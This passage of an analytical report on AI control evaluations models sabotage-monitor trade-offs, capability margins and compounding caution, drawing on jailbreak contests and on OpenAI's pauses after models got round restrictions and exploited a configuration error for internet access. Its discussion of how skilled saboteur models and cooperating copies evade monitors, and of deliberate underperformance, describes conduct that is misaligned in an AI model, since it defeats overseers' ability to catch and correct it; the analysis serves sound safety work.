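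In October, METR published its response to the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Thezvi sums up METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while agreeing that the risk is low. The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the review's conclusions did not change. METR's agreement that the risk is low is therefore an informed opinion about Anthropic's case and does not rest on new measurements of the models.

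In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such thresholds are meant to leave time to prepare, and a company loses some of that time if it learns only in November that it may have crossed one by July.

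### How long a margin lasts

If a harmful act needs more skill than the model has, the gap between the two is a safety margin. Its duration depends on how fast models improve. If ability doubles at regular intervals,

months until the margin is gone = doubling time × log₂(needed skill ÷ measured skill).

If the skill needed is four times the skill measured, ability has to double twice to close the gap. If ability doubles every four months, that takes eight months.

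| Needed skill ÷ measured skill | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 4 | 14 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 27 months | 17 months |

Large margins buy surprisingly little time. At four months per doubling, a margin ten times as large lasts only 13 months longer.

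The seven-month column uses Bengio and colleagues' figure for the length of tasks agents could handle, which is an average since 2019. Progress has since accelerated, at least at Anthropic. METR spent about 11 weeks on the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

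If growth in a skill that used to double every seven months has sped up by the same factor as the index, the skill now doubles about every 3.7 months (range 2.5 to 4.7). A fourfold margin would then last about seven months (range five to nine). This conversion is rough because the index does not measure the length of tasks, let alone stealth, and the seven-month average covers a longer period than METR's baseline. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

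Uncertainty about the model's present skill can matter even more than the doubling time. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If some harmful project required a horizon of 64 hours, a model at 16 hours would have a fourfold margin, which would last eight months if horizons doubled every four months. If the true figure were 8.5 hours, the margin would last nearly 12 months, and if it were 55 hours, less than one. Poor elicitation also shortens the margin. If the tests brought out only half of the model's true horizon, only one doubling would remain, and the margin would last four months instead of eight.

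The formula makes other assumptions that an evaluator should check:

- The skill has a scale on which "four times" means something. Task length has one, but nobody has an agreed unit of stealth.
- The dangerous skill grows as fast as the measured one. Models might improve quickly at programming and slowly at anticipating an adversary, or the reverse.
- Growth is steady. In practice it arrives with new models, and a single release could cover both doublings.
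- The needed level stays the same. It falls if the company weakens its safeguards or if copies of the model can pool their work, and rises if the safeguards improve.

Danger can also begin before the margin runs out. In the earlier plan that needed 30 changes, a model with a 5 per cent chance of being detected on each change completed the plan undetected 21 per cent of the time. If the chance of detection on each change halves every four months, that figure rises to 47 per cent after four months and 69 per cent after eight. A company that waited for a threshold to be reached before retesting would miss most of this increase.

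The formula describes a succession of models, so it does not apply to a company that keeps the same version with the same tools. People may still find better ways to use that model, which is why Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of such improvements. For a company that upgrades regularly, the time runs from when the developer tests the model, not from when someone publishes the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind's safety case to state which observations would invalidate it, especially since developers are working to improve many of the abilities it lists as missing.

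Reviews also take time. On 5 November, METR published its conclusion about Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had by then finished training two newer models. At four months per doubling, a 113-day delay uses up nearly half of an eight-month margin.

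## How much usefulness is lost by preparing for the strongest opponent?

An evaluator who doubts that a model is as weak as it appeared in tests can prepare for a stronger opponent. The extra caution reduces usefulness, which is the amount and quality of work the company gets from the model once the safeguards are in place. Evaluators can estimate this loss with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics.

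Suppose the coding company has grown and its model now completes 10,000 tasks a day. The monitor gives each task a suspicion score. Scores for harmless tasks follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). Scores for harmful tasks follow N(d,1), the same curve centred on d. The larger d is, the more easily the monitor can tell harmful tasks from harmless ones. d depends on the opponent as well as the monitor, because a skilled saboteur's work looks more like ordinary work.

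Engineers spend ten minutes reviewing each task that scores above a threshold. For now, assume that a review always catches a flaw, so that the threshold alone determines the miss rate. The company wants to miss 5 per cent of harmful tasks at most. Since 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average,

threshold = d − 1.645

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(d − 1.645),

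where Φ(x) is the share of N(0,1) that lies below x.

For a clumsy opponent with d = 3, the threshold is 1.355 and the false alarm rate is 8.8 per cent. The engineers review about 877 harmless tasks a day, which takes 146 hours, a full day's work for about 18 people. For a skilled opponent with d = 1.5, the threshold drops to −0.145, which is below the average score of a harmless task. The false alarm rate rises to 55.8 per cent, and the reviews take 929 hours, a full day's work for about 116 people.

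If the company prepares for the clumsy opponent and faces the skilled one, it saves 783 hours a day but misses 44 per cent of harmful tasks instead of 5 per cent. If it prepares for the skilled opponent and faces the clumsy one, the extra hours still reduce the miss rate from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

### The curve of usefulness against safety

The company can also choose a different miss rate. The table gives the share of harmless tasks that engineers would have to review at each rate.

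| Miss rate | False alarms, clumsy opponent (d = 3) | False alarms, skilled opponent (d = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 41.4% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 55.8% |
| 1% | 25.0% | 79.6% |
| 0.1% | 53.6% | 94.4% |

A graph can show this trade-off, with the share of harmful tasks caught along the bottom and the share of harmless tasks that go through without review up the side. Every curve starts at the top left, where the company reviews nothing, and ends at the bottom right, where it reviews everything. A useless monitor, which can't tell harmful tasks from harmless ones, gives a straight diagonal line. The clumsy opponent's curve stays nearly flat until the company catches 90 per cent of harmful tasks, when 96 per cent of harmless ones still go through without review, and then drops steeply. The skilled opponent's curve falls much earlier, and at the same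 90 per cent only 59 per cent of harmless tasks go through without review.

The steepness at any point is the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at the threshold. Catching one more percentage point of harmful tasks adds about

exp(d²/2 − d × threshold)

percentage points of false alarms. At a miss rate of 20 per cent, that is 0.14 points for the clumsy opponent and 1.15 for the skilled one. At 5 per cent it is 1.5 and 3.8. A strict target can therefore cost as much as a strong opponent. Cutting the clumsy opponent's miss rate to 0.1 per cent requires almost as many reviews as holding the skilled opponent's to 5 per cent.

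Each safeguard has a separate curve for each opponent, so the ranking of two monitors can reverse when the opponent changes, as it did for monitors X and Y earlier. Suppose one monitor looks for suspicious commands and another examines what the changed program does when it runs. Clumsy saboteurs use suspicious commands, so a designer who tunes a monitor on their work will give those commands a lot of weight. A skilled saboteur avoids them, so d might fall from 3 to 1 for the command monitor, but only from 2.5 to 2 for the behaviour monitor. To hold the miss rate at 5 per cent, the company would need the following review time each day.

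| Monitor | Clumsy opponent | Skilled opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Command monitor | 146 hours | 1,234 hours |
| Behaviour monitor | 327 hours | 602 hours |

In a test with only the clumsy opponent, the company needs 181 fewer hours a day with the command monitor than with the other monitor. But if it buys the command monitor and then has to prepare for the skilled opponent, the company needs 632 more hours a day than with the other monitor. The better purchase depends on how likely each opponent is.

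### The price of robustness

Mathematicians have measured a similar trade-off in planning under uncertainty. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim considered how to choose among 200 items to put in a bag that can carry 4,000 units of weight. Each item has a value and an expected weight, but its true weight could be up to 10 per cent higher or lower. The planner wants the most valuable selection that the bag can still carry.

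A planner who ignores the uncertainty in the weights selects items worth 5,592. These fill the bag to its limit, so if errors in either direction are equally likely, the bag will be too heavy about half the time. The most cautious planner assumes that all 200 items weigh 10 per cent more than expected, which reduces the value to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 per cent.

Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number Γ of items that might all have their greatest possible weight at once. The plan must satisfy

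total expected weight + the Γ largest possible excesses among the chosen items ≤ 4,000.

With Γ at about 37, the value is 5,506, a loss of 1.5 per cent, and the chance that the bag is too heavy is at most 0.6 per cent. The planner gets nearly all the protection of full caution and loses less than a third as much value.

That probability depends on the weights varying independently, with errors equally likely in either direction. An opponent who could choose the weights would make every item heavy. Even against this opponent, the bag is guaranteed to stay within its limit as long as no more than 36 items are overweight, whichever items the opponent picks. The useful counterpart in a control evaluation is a limit on how many things an opponent can do at once. Only evaluators with good evidence for that limit can use it to reduce the loss of usefulness.

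The loss is also small partly because this problem has 200 small items, so a planner can usually leave out a few that are worth little. If the only item weighed exactly 4,000, the bag's limit, a cautious planner with any uncertainty about its weight would have to leave the bag empty. *On the Robust Knapsack Problem* calculates the exact maximum loss of value for every combination of the size of the possible errors and the number of items affected.

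Machine-learning defences once gave up much more usefulness for the robustness they gained. Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the stronger of the two image defences that survived the tests by Athalye and colleagues in 2017. On a standard set of small photographs, their ordinary classifier labelled 95.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly but only 3.5 per cent of attacked ones. Training on attacks raised accuracy on attacked images to 45.8 per cent and lowered it on unaltered ones to 87.3. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74 per cent on attacked images and 94 per cent on unaltered ones from the same set, using much larger models and far more training data. Ordinary classifiers were close to 100 per cent by then, so robustness still reduced accuracy, but extra computing had made up for much of the earlier loss.

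### Anthropic's classifiers

The clearest figures for a safeguard on a commercial language model concern misuse by people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes programs that read users' questions to Claude and its answers, and block material that could help someone make a weapon. The prototype prioritized stopping attackers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, no participant found a universal jailbreak, a way to get detailed answers to almost all the forbidden questions. But the prototype would also have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, which the researchers called impractical. That rate is not far from the 55.8 per cent in the example of the skilled opponent.

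Later versions refused far less.

| Version | Subject | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% |
| 2025 improved method | The same | About 1.74% |
| 2025 improved method | Chemical weapons only | 0.38% more than without it |
| 2026 successor | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% |

The drop from 44 per cent to 0.38 per cent exaggerates the improvement in 2025, because the second figure is for a narrower subject. On the same subject, the improved method still cut refusals by a factor of about 25. Sharma and colleagues also found that it resisted attacks from the earlier contest better than the prototype did, although no participant had designed attacks specifically for it.

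The chemical-weapons version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's blog post about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a harder test that followed. In a week-long public trial, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking this cheaper version, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. This means we can't assume that refusals fell without any loss of security, though it doesn't prove that the prototype was stronger, since the two contests had different questions and rules.

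The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), again reduced both the extra computation and the needless refusals. It first replaced the two separate classifiers with a single one that reads each answer alongside the question, which increased the classifiers' compute by half. It then added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute, reads everything and passes on about a tenth of the traffic for closer examination. This first classifier can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone, because it only escalates conversations. Finally, the paper added a check that reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer.

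The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the improved but compute-intensive classifier. Increasing a 23.7 per cent compute overhead by half and then dividing it by 40 gives about 0.9 per cent, close to the roughly 1 per cent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system revealed one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

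Opinions about how much overhead is acceptable also changed. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented 0.38 per cent more refusals and 23.7 per cent more computing as compatible with practical use. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who were presenting a system with less overhead, wrote that these same increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system.

The method from this work is safer to reuse in a control evaluation than the numbers are. In Anthropic's automated tests in 2025, 86 per cent of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them, so about 5 per cent of the otherwise successful attacks got through. If the scores had followed the bell curves above, a 5 per cent miss rate with 0.38 per cent false alarms would imply a d of about 4.3. For a sabotage monitor, d may be far smaller, because a deliberate flaw in a program can look much like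 an honest mistake, while instructions for making a chemical weapon look very different from most people's questions.

### OpenAI's pauses and halting rules

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much usefulness is lost when a company guards against its own models. During internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods, staff saw it get round restrictions, and the company paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitor it added before restoring limited access. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may restart the session after a false alarm. OpenAI called the first version "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

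The attack on Hugging Face in July led to much broader restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

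OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It quantified only the computing used for monitoring, which is roughly 20 per cent of the amount used by the monitored work and varies widely between types of work. At that rate, every 100 units of monitored work require another 20 for monitoring, which is a sixth of the combined total. Monitoring's share of a whole cluster may be smaller, since a cluster may also run jobs that need no monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) therefore overstates the share by equating it with a fifth of a cluster. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself instead of charging customers.

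The rule for halting work is strict about uncertainty. When the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The cost of such a rule is roughly

false alarms per day × share still unresolved after 30 minutes × hours lost per pause.

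If the company had 20 false alarms a day, and a quarter of them went unresolved and stopped work for eight hours each, it would lose 40 hours of running time a day. That would hardly matter if the loss were spread across thousands of small jobs, but if each alarm stopped the same enormous training run, the run would barely progress. The planner would have nothing small to give up, as with the bag that holds a single heavy item. OpenAI's August announcement gives the time limit but none of the three quantities in the formula.

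In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October. With the earlier two-week pause, that made 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. This percentage doesn't measure lost progress, because the pauses covered different work and staff used the time. During the second pause, teams of agents attacked OpenAI's research environments and found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired. Some of the burden continued after the restart, since the company barred internet access when it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

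None of these figures from Anthropic and OpenAI isolates how much usefulness is lost by assuming a stronger opponent. OpenAI was reacting to what its agents had already done, and it tightened monitoring, network access and training together. To measure that loss, a company would have to design one set of safeguards for a realistic opponent and another for a worst-case one, then run the same work under both. It would need to record the engineers' hours, the delays and the quality of the finished work, as well as the computing used.

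### Indirect costs and cheaper designs

Strict safeguards can delay the research that would improve them. Staff have to run a dangerous model to test it, so restricting its use also restricts the tests. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI staff said they had slowed testing while they upgraded security. Many of the jobs involving Astra, a new model with strong hacking skills, then stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment work first, which reduces the delay to that research but doesn't eliminate it.

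Such delays can add many hours of reviewing. Suppose researchers at the coding company could raise the skilled opponent's d from 1.5 to 3 with a better monitor, cutting the review time from 929 hours a day to 146. Each month's delay to their work would then add about 23,000 hours of reviewing.

Alarm fatigue could undo some of the protection the company is paying for. The calculations so far assumed that engineers catch every flaw in the tasks they review. Suppose they catch 90 per cent when they review 877 tasks a day. With the lenient threshold, 56 per cent of the skilled opponent's flaws reach them, so they catch about 50 per cent of all its flaws. The strict threshold sends them 95 per cent of the flaws, along with more than six times as many harmless tasks. If fatigue lowers their catch rate below about 53 per cent, they catch fewer flaws with the strict threshold than with the lenient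 one. The company could avoid this by hiring more engineers, but even rested people may lose concentration when almost every alarm is false. An evaluator can check for this by measuring the reviewers' performance at the workload they will actually have.

Companies are also more likely to abandon expensive safeguards than cheap ones when competitors move faster. Suppose a strict safeguard misses 5 per cent of attempts, but the company has a 30 per cent chance of switching it off under commercial pressure and letting everything through. Its expected miss rate is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100, or 33.5 per cent. A lighter safeguard that misses 20 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of being switched off, has an expected miss rate of 24 per cent. These chances are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Anthropic's prototype is at least one case of a strong safeguard that was too expensive to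 use as it stood. OpenAI's pauses are evidence on the other side, since the company accepted serious delays while spending heavily and preparing to go public.

The best answer to all three worries is that the loss of usefulness isn't fixed. Anthropic kept a demanding standard for attackers and found ways to meet it that sacrifice less usefulness. Similarly, The Next Web reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should last as long as a developer needs to reach a safety standard, rather than for a fixed time. On that view, better engineering shortens the pause without lowering the standard.

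In the signal detection model, better design means a larger d. If a new monitor raises d by 1 for both opponents, the clumsy one requires 15 hours of reviews a day instead of 146, and the skilled one requires 327 instead of 929. Preparing for the skilled opponent then takes 312 more hours a day than preparing for the clumsy one, down from 783, but the ratio between the two rises from about six to about 21. Although the review time for the skilled opponent has fallen by nearly two-thirds, a company that looks at the ratio may feel that caution has become more excessive.

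The company could also copy Anthropic's two-stage design and have a more capable program examine flagged tasks before engineers see them. If that program cleared 90 per cent of the false alarms, the reviews needed against the skilled opponent would take 93 hours a day instead of 929. But if it also wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the harmful tasks it saw, the overall miss rate would rise from 5 per cent to almost 10. Getting back to 5 per cent would require each stage to miss only about 2.5 per cent, and the first would have to flag 68 per cent of harmless tasks instead of 56. The saving could still be large, but the computing bill would grow, and the opponent would have two chances to deceive a program before any person looked.

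A better-behaved model might also lose less usefulness to control measures, because it would be flagged and interrupted less often. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that had become better at hiding its misbehaviour would also draw fewer flags, so a company shouldn't relax its threshold on that evidence alone.

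## Do several cautious assumptions add up to an excessive one?

In the signal detection example, preparing for a more skilled opponent raised the company's review time from 146 hours a day to 929. An evaluator also has to make assumptions about the opponent's knowledge, coordination and patience. Each cautious assumption may be sensible on its own, but together they may describe an opponent far stronger than any the company is likely to face.

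Regulators of toxic chemicals have a similar problem, and researchers have used data to debate it since the 1980s. To estimate a cancer risk, analysts multiply several uncertain quantities, such as how much of a chemical escapes, how much of it people take in and how dangerous each dose is. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made cautious assumptions about many of these quantities.

### Errors that multiply

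*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes some of these choices. The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Its estimate of the greatest individual risk was for someone who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. To convert doses from mice to people, it scaled by surface area instead of weight, which made the estimated risk about 13 times higher.

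If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. When analysts estimated the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, they tried two values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could tell which combination was best, but under its standard procedure EPA would have used the most cautious value at every step.

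Nichols and Zeckhauser also argue that uneven caution can make people less safe. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may restrict B instead of A. The coding company could make the same mistake. If it greatly overstates the danger from a model that knows the monitor's settings but only slightly overstates the danger from copies that cooperate, it may spend money hiding the settings when isolating the copies would help more.

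### Caution at waste sites

The best data come from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA had decided that no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the people who might be exposed to a site should face a cancer risk above the clean-up goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that EPA's technical guidance was much more cautious than this decision required, because it told analysts to combine many cautious values.

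Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect at 141 sites by replacing EPA's cautious values for contaminant concentration, length of exposure and amount swallowed with means. EPA's values gave risk estimates 27 times as high as the means did, which is what three factors would produce if each were three times its mean. With the means, clean-up would have been optional for EPA at more than 40 per cent of the sites that required it.

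This result shows that the cautious values affected decisions, but not that the decisions were wrong, since a cautious estimate is meant to be higher than the mean. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997), a companion study of 150 sites, found a median cost of $384 million per cancer case prevented, even using EPA's assumptions about exposure.

They also examined EPA's practice of planning for people who might one day live on a site. If EPA cleaned up only sites above a fixed level of cancer risk, ignoring these future residents would reduce the number of clean-ups from 126 to 86 and save about $420 million. The number of cancers prevented would barely fall, from 713 to 710, but this count covered only people exposed under current land use, so it could hardly have shown any harm to future residents. The number of people protected from other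 health risks would fall by more, from 110,000 to 97,000.

### Four cautious settings

An evaluator can work out how cautious a combination of settings is. A quantity has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. Suppose the risk is a product of independent lognormal factors, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. A lognormal distribution suits quantities that could be several times higher or lower than the best guess.

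Setting each of n factors at its 95th percentile puts each one 1.645σ above the middle of its curve. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the combined setting is n × 1.645σ above the middle. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √n × σ, which puts the combined setting 1.645 × √n standard deviations above the middle.

| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true product is higher |
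|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.0th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 |

Critics of EPA sometimes used a shortcut that made its caution look more extreme. If an estimate used three factors, each with a 5% chance of being set too low, they would cube 0.05 and conclude that the estimate had only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being too low. Finkel points out in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that this is only the chance that all three settings are too low. The true risk can also exceed the estimate when one factor is far above its setting and the others are below theirs.

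For the coding company, suppose the evaluator's best guess is that 0.1 per cent of the model's sabotage attempts would succeed. Suppose also that setting any one of the model's skill, knowledge, coordination or patience at its 95th percentile triples that rate. Setting all four there gives 0.1 × 3⁴ = 8.1 per cent, far above the company's limit of 1 per cent.

If the four parts are independent, the 95th percentile of the success rate is 0.1 × 3², or 0.9 per cent, which is within the limit. To plan for the 95th percentile overall, an evaluator would need to set each part at about its 79th percentile. An evaluator who set each part at its 95th would reject a model that met the intended standard.

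(This multiplication works only while the success rate is low, because a rate can't exceed 100 per cent. It also assumes that the four parts do not interact, although knowing the monitor's settings may be of little use to a model without the skill to exploit them.)

### Abilities that rise together

The main objection to this calculation is that its four parts are probably not independent. A generally more capable model is likely to be better at writing flaws, working out how a monitor behaves and following a long plan. If the evaluator's tests failed to bring out the model's best performance, or the model held back on purpose, several estimates could be too low for the same reason. In the attack on Hugging Face, one message board let the agents both coordinate and store shared knowledge.

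Finkel raises the same problem for chemicals. If analysts overlook a route by which a chemical reaches people, they may underestimate both the average concentration and the number of people exposed.

If every pair of logarithms has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

For four factors, this is 2σ when ρ is 0, about 3.16σ when ρ is 0.5 and 4σ when ρ is 1. The more closely the factors are related, the less their errors cancel.

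| Correlation | Percentile of the combined setting (8.1%) | Chance that the true rate is higher | 95th percentile of the success rate | Setting for each part that gives the 95th percentile overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9% | 79th |
| 0.5 | 98th | 1 in 53 | 3.2% | 90th |
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 8.1% | 95th |

If the correlation is 0.5, the combined setting is still more cautious than the evaluator intended. But the company would be right to reject the model, because even the correct 95th percentile is above the company's limit.

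The correlation is therefore worth debating, though it is hard to estimate. A perfect correlation seems unlikely, because METR found agents strong at software projects but markedly weaker at stealth, and what a model knows about the monitor depends partly on which files the company lets it open. But an evaluator who takes seriously the possibility of deliberate underperformance should assume a fairly high correlation.

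### Lenient assumptions in the same estimate

Finkel also defends EPA more broadly, arguing that its estimates contained lenient assumptions as well as cautious ones. Analysts usually assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to a carcinogen, but Finkel cites evidence that 5 per cent of people could be about 25 times as susceptible as the average person. EPA's method of estimating the risk at low doses from tests at high doses could also be lenient, despite its reputation for extreme caution. For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, extrapolating from high doses gave a potency nine times lower than tests at low doses did.

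Correcting only the cautious assumptions can make an estimate worse. At a copper smelter in Tacoma, closer study cut EPA's estimate of arsenic emissions from the main stacks by a factor of about four. It also roughly doubled the estimate for leaks near the ground, where people were more likely to breathe the arsenic, and the two corrections tended to cancel each other out.

Finkel also cites a comparison by Allen, Crump and Shipp of 23 substances for which researchers had data on human cancer. Potency estimates based on animals were about right on average, with large errors in both directions. Critics could object that the comparison leaves out chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but have no known effect on people. Even if the comparison is sound, it is compatible with the Superfund result, because it concerns potency, while Viscusi and colleagues changed only the assumptions about exposure.

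Finkel also argues that an estimate can look extreme as a percentile and still be close to the mean. Suppose the best guess is one death a year, with a 20 per cent chance that the true figure is 0.1 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 10. The mean is 2.62, more than twice the best guess, because the high possibility raises the mean much more than the low one reduces it. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), an appendix by one member of a committee on which Finkel sat, extends this argument. If the uncertainty is wide enough, each factor's mean is above its 95th percentile, so adding more "cautious" factors makes the estimate less cautious relative to the mean.

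For lognormal factors, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile only when the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the middle value. In the coding company's example, the 95th percentile is three times the middle value and the mean is only 1.25 times. The argument doesn't explain away the Superfund result either, because Viscusi and colleagues compared EPA's values with means.

Control evaluations often make lenient assumptions, which can leave a test with three worst-case features less cautious than it looks. Suppose the company's red team sets skill, knowledge and patience each at the 95th percentile, but plays only one copy of the model at a time, which puts coordination at its 5th percentile. The success rate is then 0.1 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 0.9 per cent. That is the 95th percentile if the four parts are independent, but only the 85th if their correlation is 0.5.

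Even if the errors cancel out overall, the company may choose the wrong safeguards. A test with one copy of the model can't show how several copies might split a flaw between them, however skilled the one copy is. If the company responds by improving its monitoring of single changes, several copies could still insert a flaw by each adding part of it.

Companies can also overstate what caution will cost them. Finkel gives the example of a proposed US limit on workplace exposure to vinyl chloride. In 1974 an industry study claimed that manufacturers would have to raise the price of PVC plastic by about 80 per cent or shut down. By April 1975 the major producers expected an increase of only about 5 per cent. An evaluator who corrects for excessive caution about the opponent should be just as critical of the estimate of how much less useful the safeguards make the AI.

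### What an evaluator should disclose

The two sides disagree about how cautious the final figure should be. Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the expected value, and to reflect any special aversion to a harm in how much they will spend to prevent it. Finkel replies that every choice of summary figure involves a value judgement. Choosing the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, while choosing the median treats them as equally bad. He also objects to averaging contradictory theories, because the average can describe a situation that neither theory allows.

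They agree that analysts should reveal how cautious their estimates are. Viscusi and Hamilton observe that EPA did not state explicitly how cautious its estimates were. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that officials who know that estimates are inflated may discount them, each by a different amount. Finkel wants decision-makers to see the whole range of possible risks, with probabilities, and then choose a level of caution openly. The National Academies appendix adds that this level should be roughly constant across assessments, so that people can compare the results.

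A control evaluator could do this in a short table. For the test with only one copy, it might look like this.

| Part of the opponent | Assumption in the test | Direction | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Expert programmers help write the flaws | Cautious | × 3 |
| Knowledge | Red team has a full description of the monitor | Cautious | × 3 |
| Coordination | One copy works alone | Lenient | ÷ 3 |
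| Patience | Red team waits for its best opportunity | Cautious | × 3 |
| All four together | | Cautious | × 9 (95th percentile if independent, 85th if the correlation is 0.5) |

The evaluator can estimate each assumption's effect by changing one at a time and rerunning the test. If the assumptions interact, multiplying these effects will not give the combined effect, so measuring it requires a separate run with all four parts at the evaluator's best guess. The percentiles will still depend on judgement, and the evaluator should give them for more than one correlation, especially when, as here, the choice of correlation determines whether the test was as cautious as the company intended.

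## How do security rules set the strength of the attacker?

A company that publishes its assumptions about the opponent has still chosen them itself, but owners of American nuclear power plants don't choose theirs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, gives owners a written description of the attacker they must be able to stop. Security specialists call this a design basis threat.

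### A written attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had design basis threats, which describe the attacks that nuclear plants must prepare for, in its regulations since 1979. The current version, in the *Purpose and scope* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes attackers who have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to attack. They may carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, and may come in several groups through several entrances. Plants must also prepare for an internal threat, bombs in vehicles or boats, and a cyber attack. The public rule doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. NRC gives those details only to plant owners, because they could help a real attacker.

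Another rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), excuses plant owners from protecting against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). It traces the exclusion to officials' worry that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida.

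The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a similar division in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), which advises each state to set a threshold of attacker capability. The plant's operator is mainly responsible for defending against attackers below the threshold, and the state for defending against those above it, although the operator may still have to help the state.

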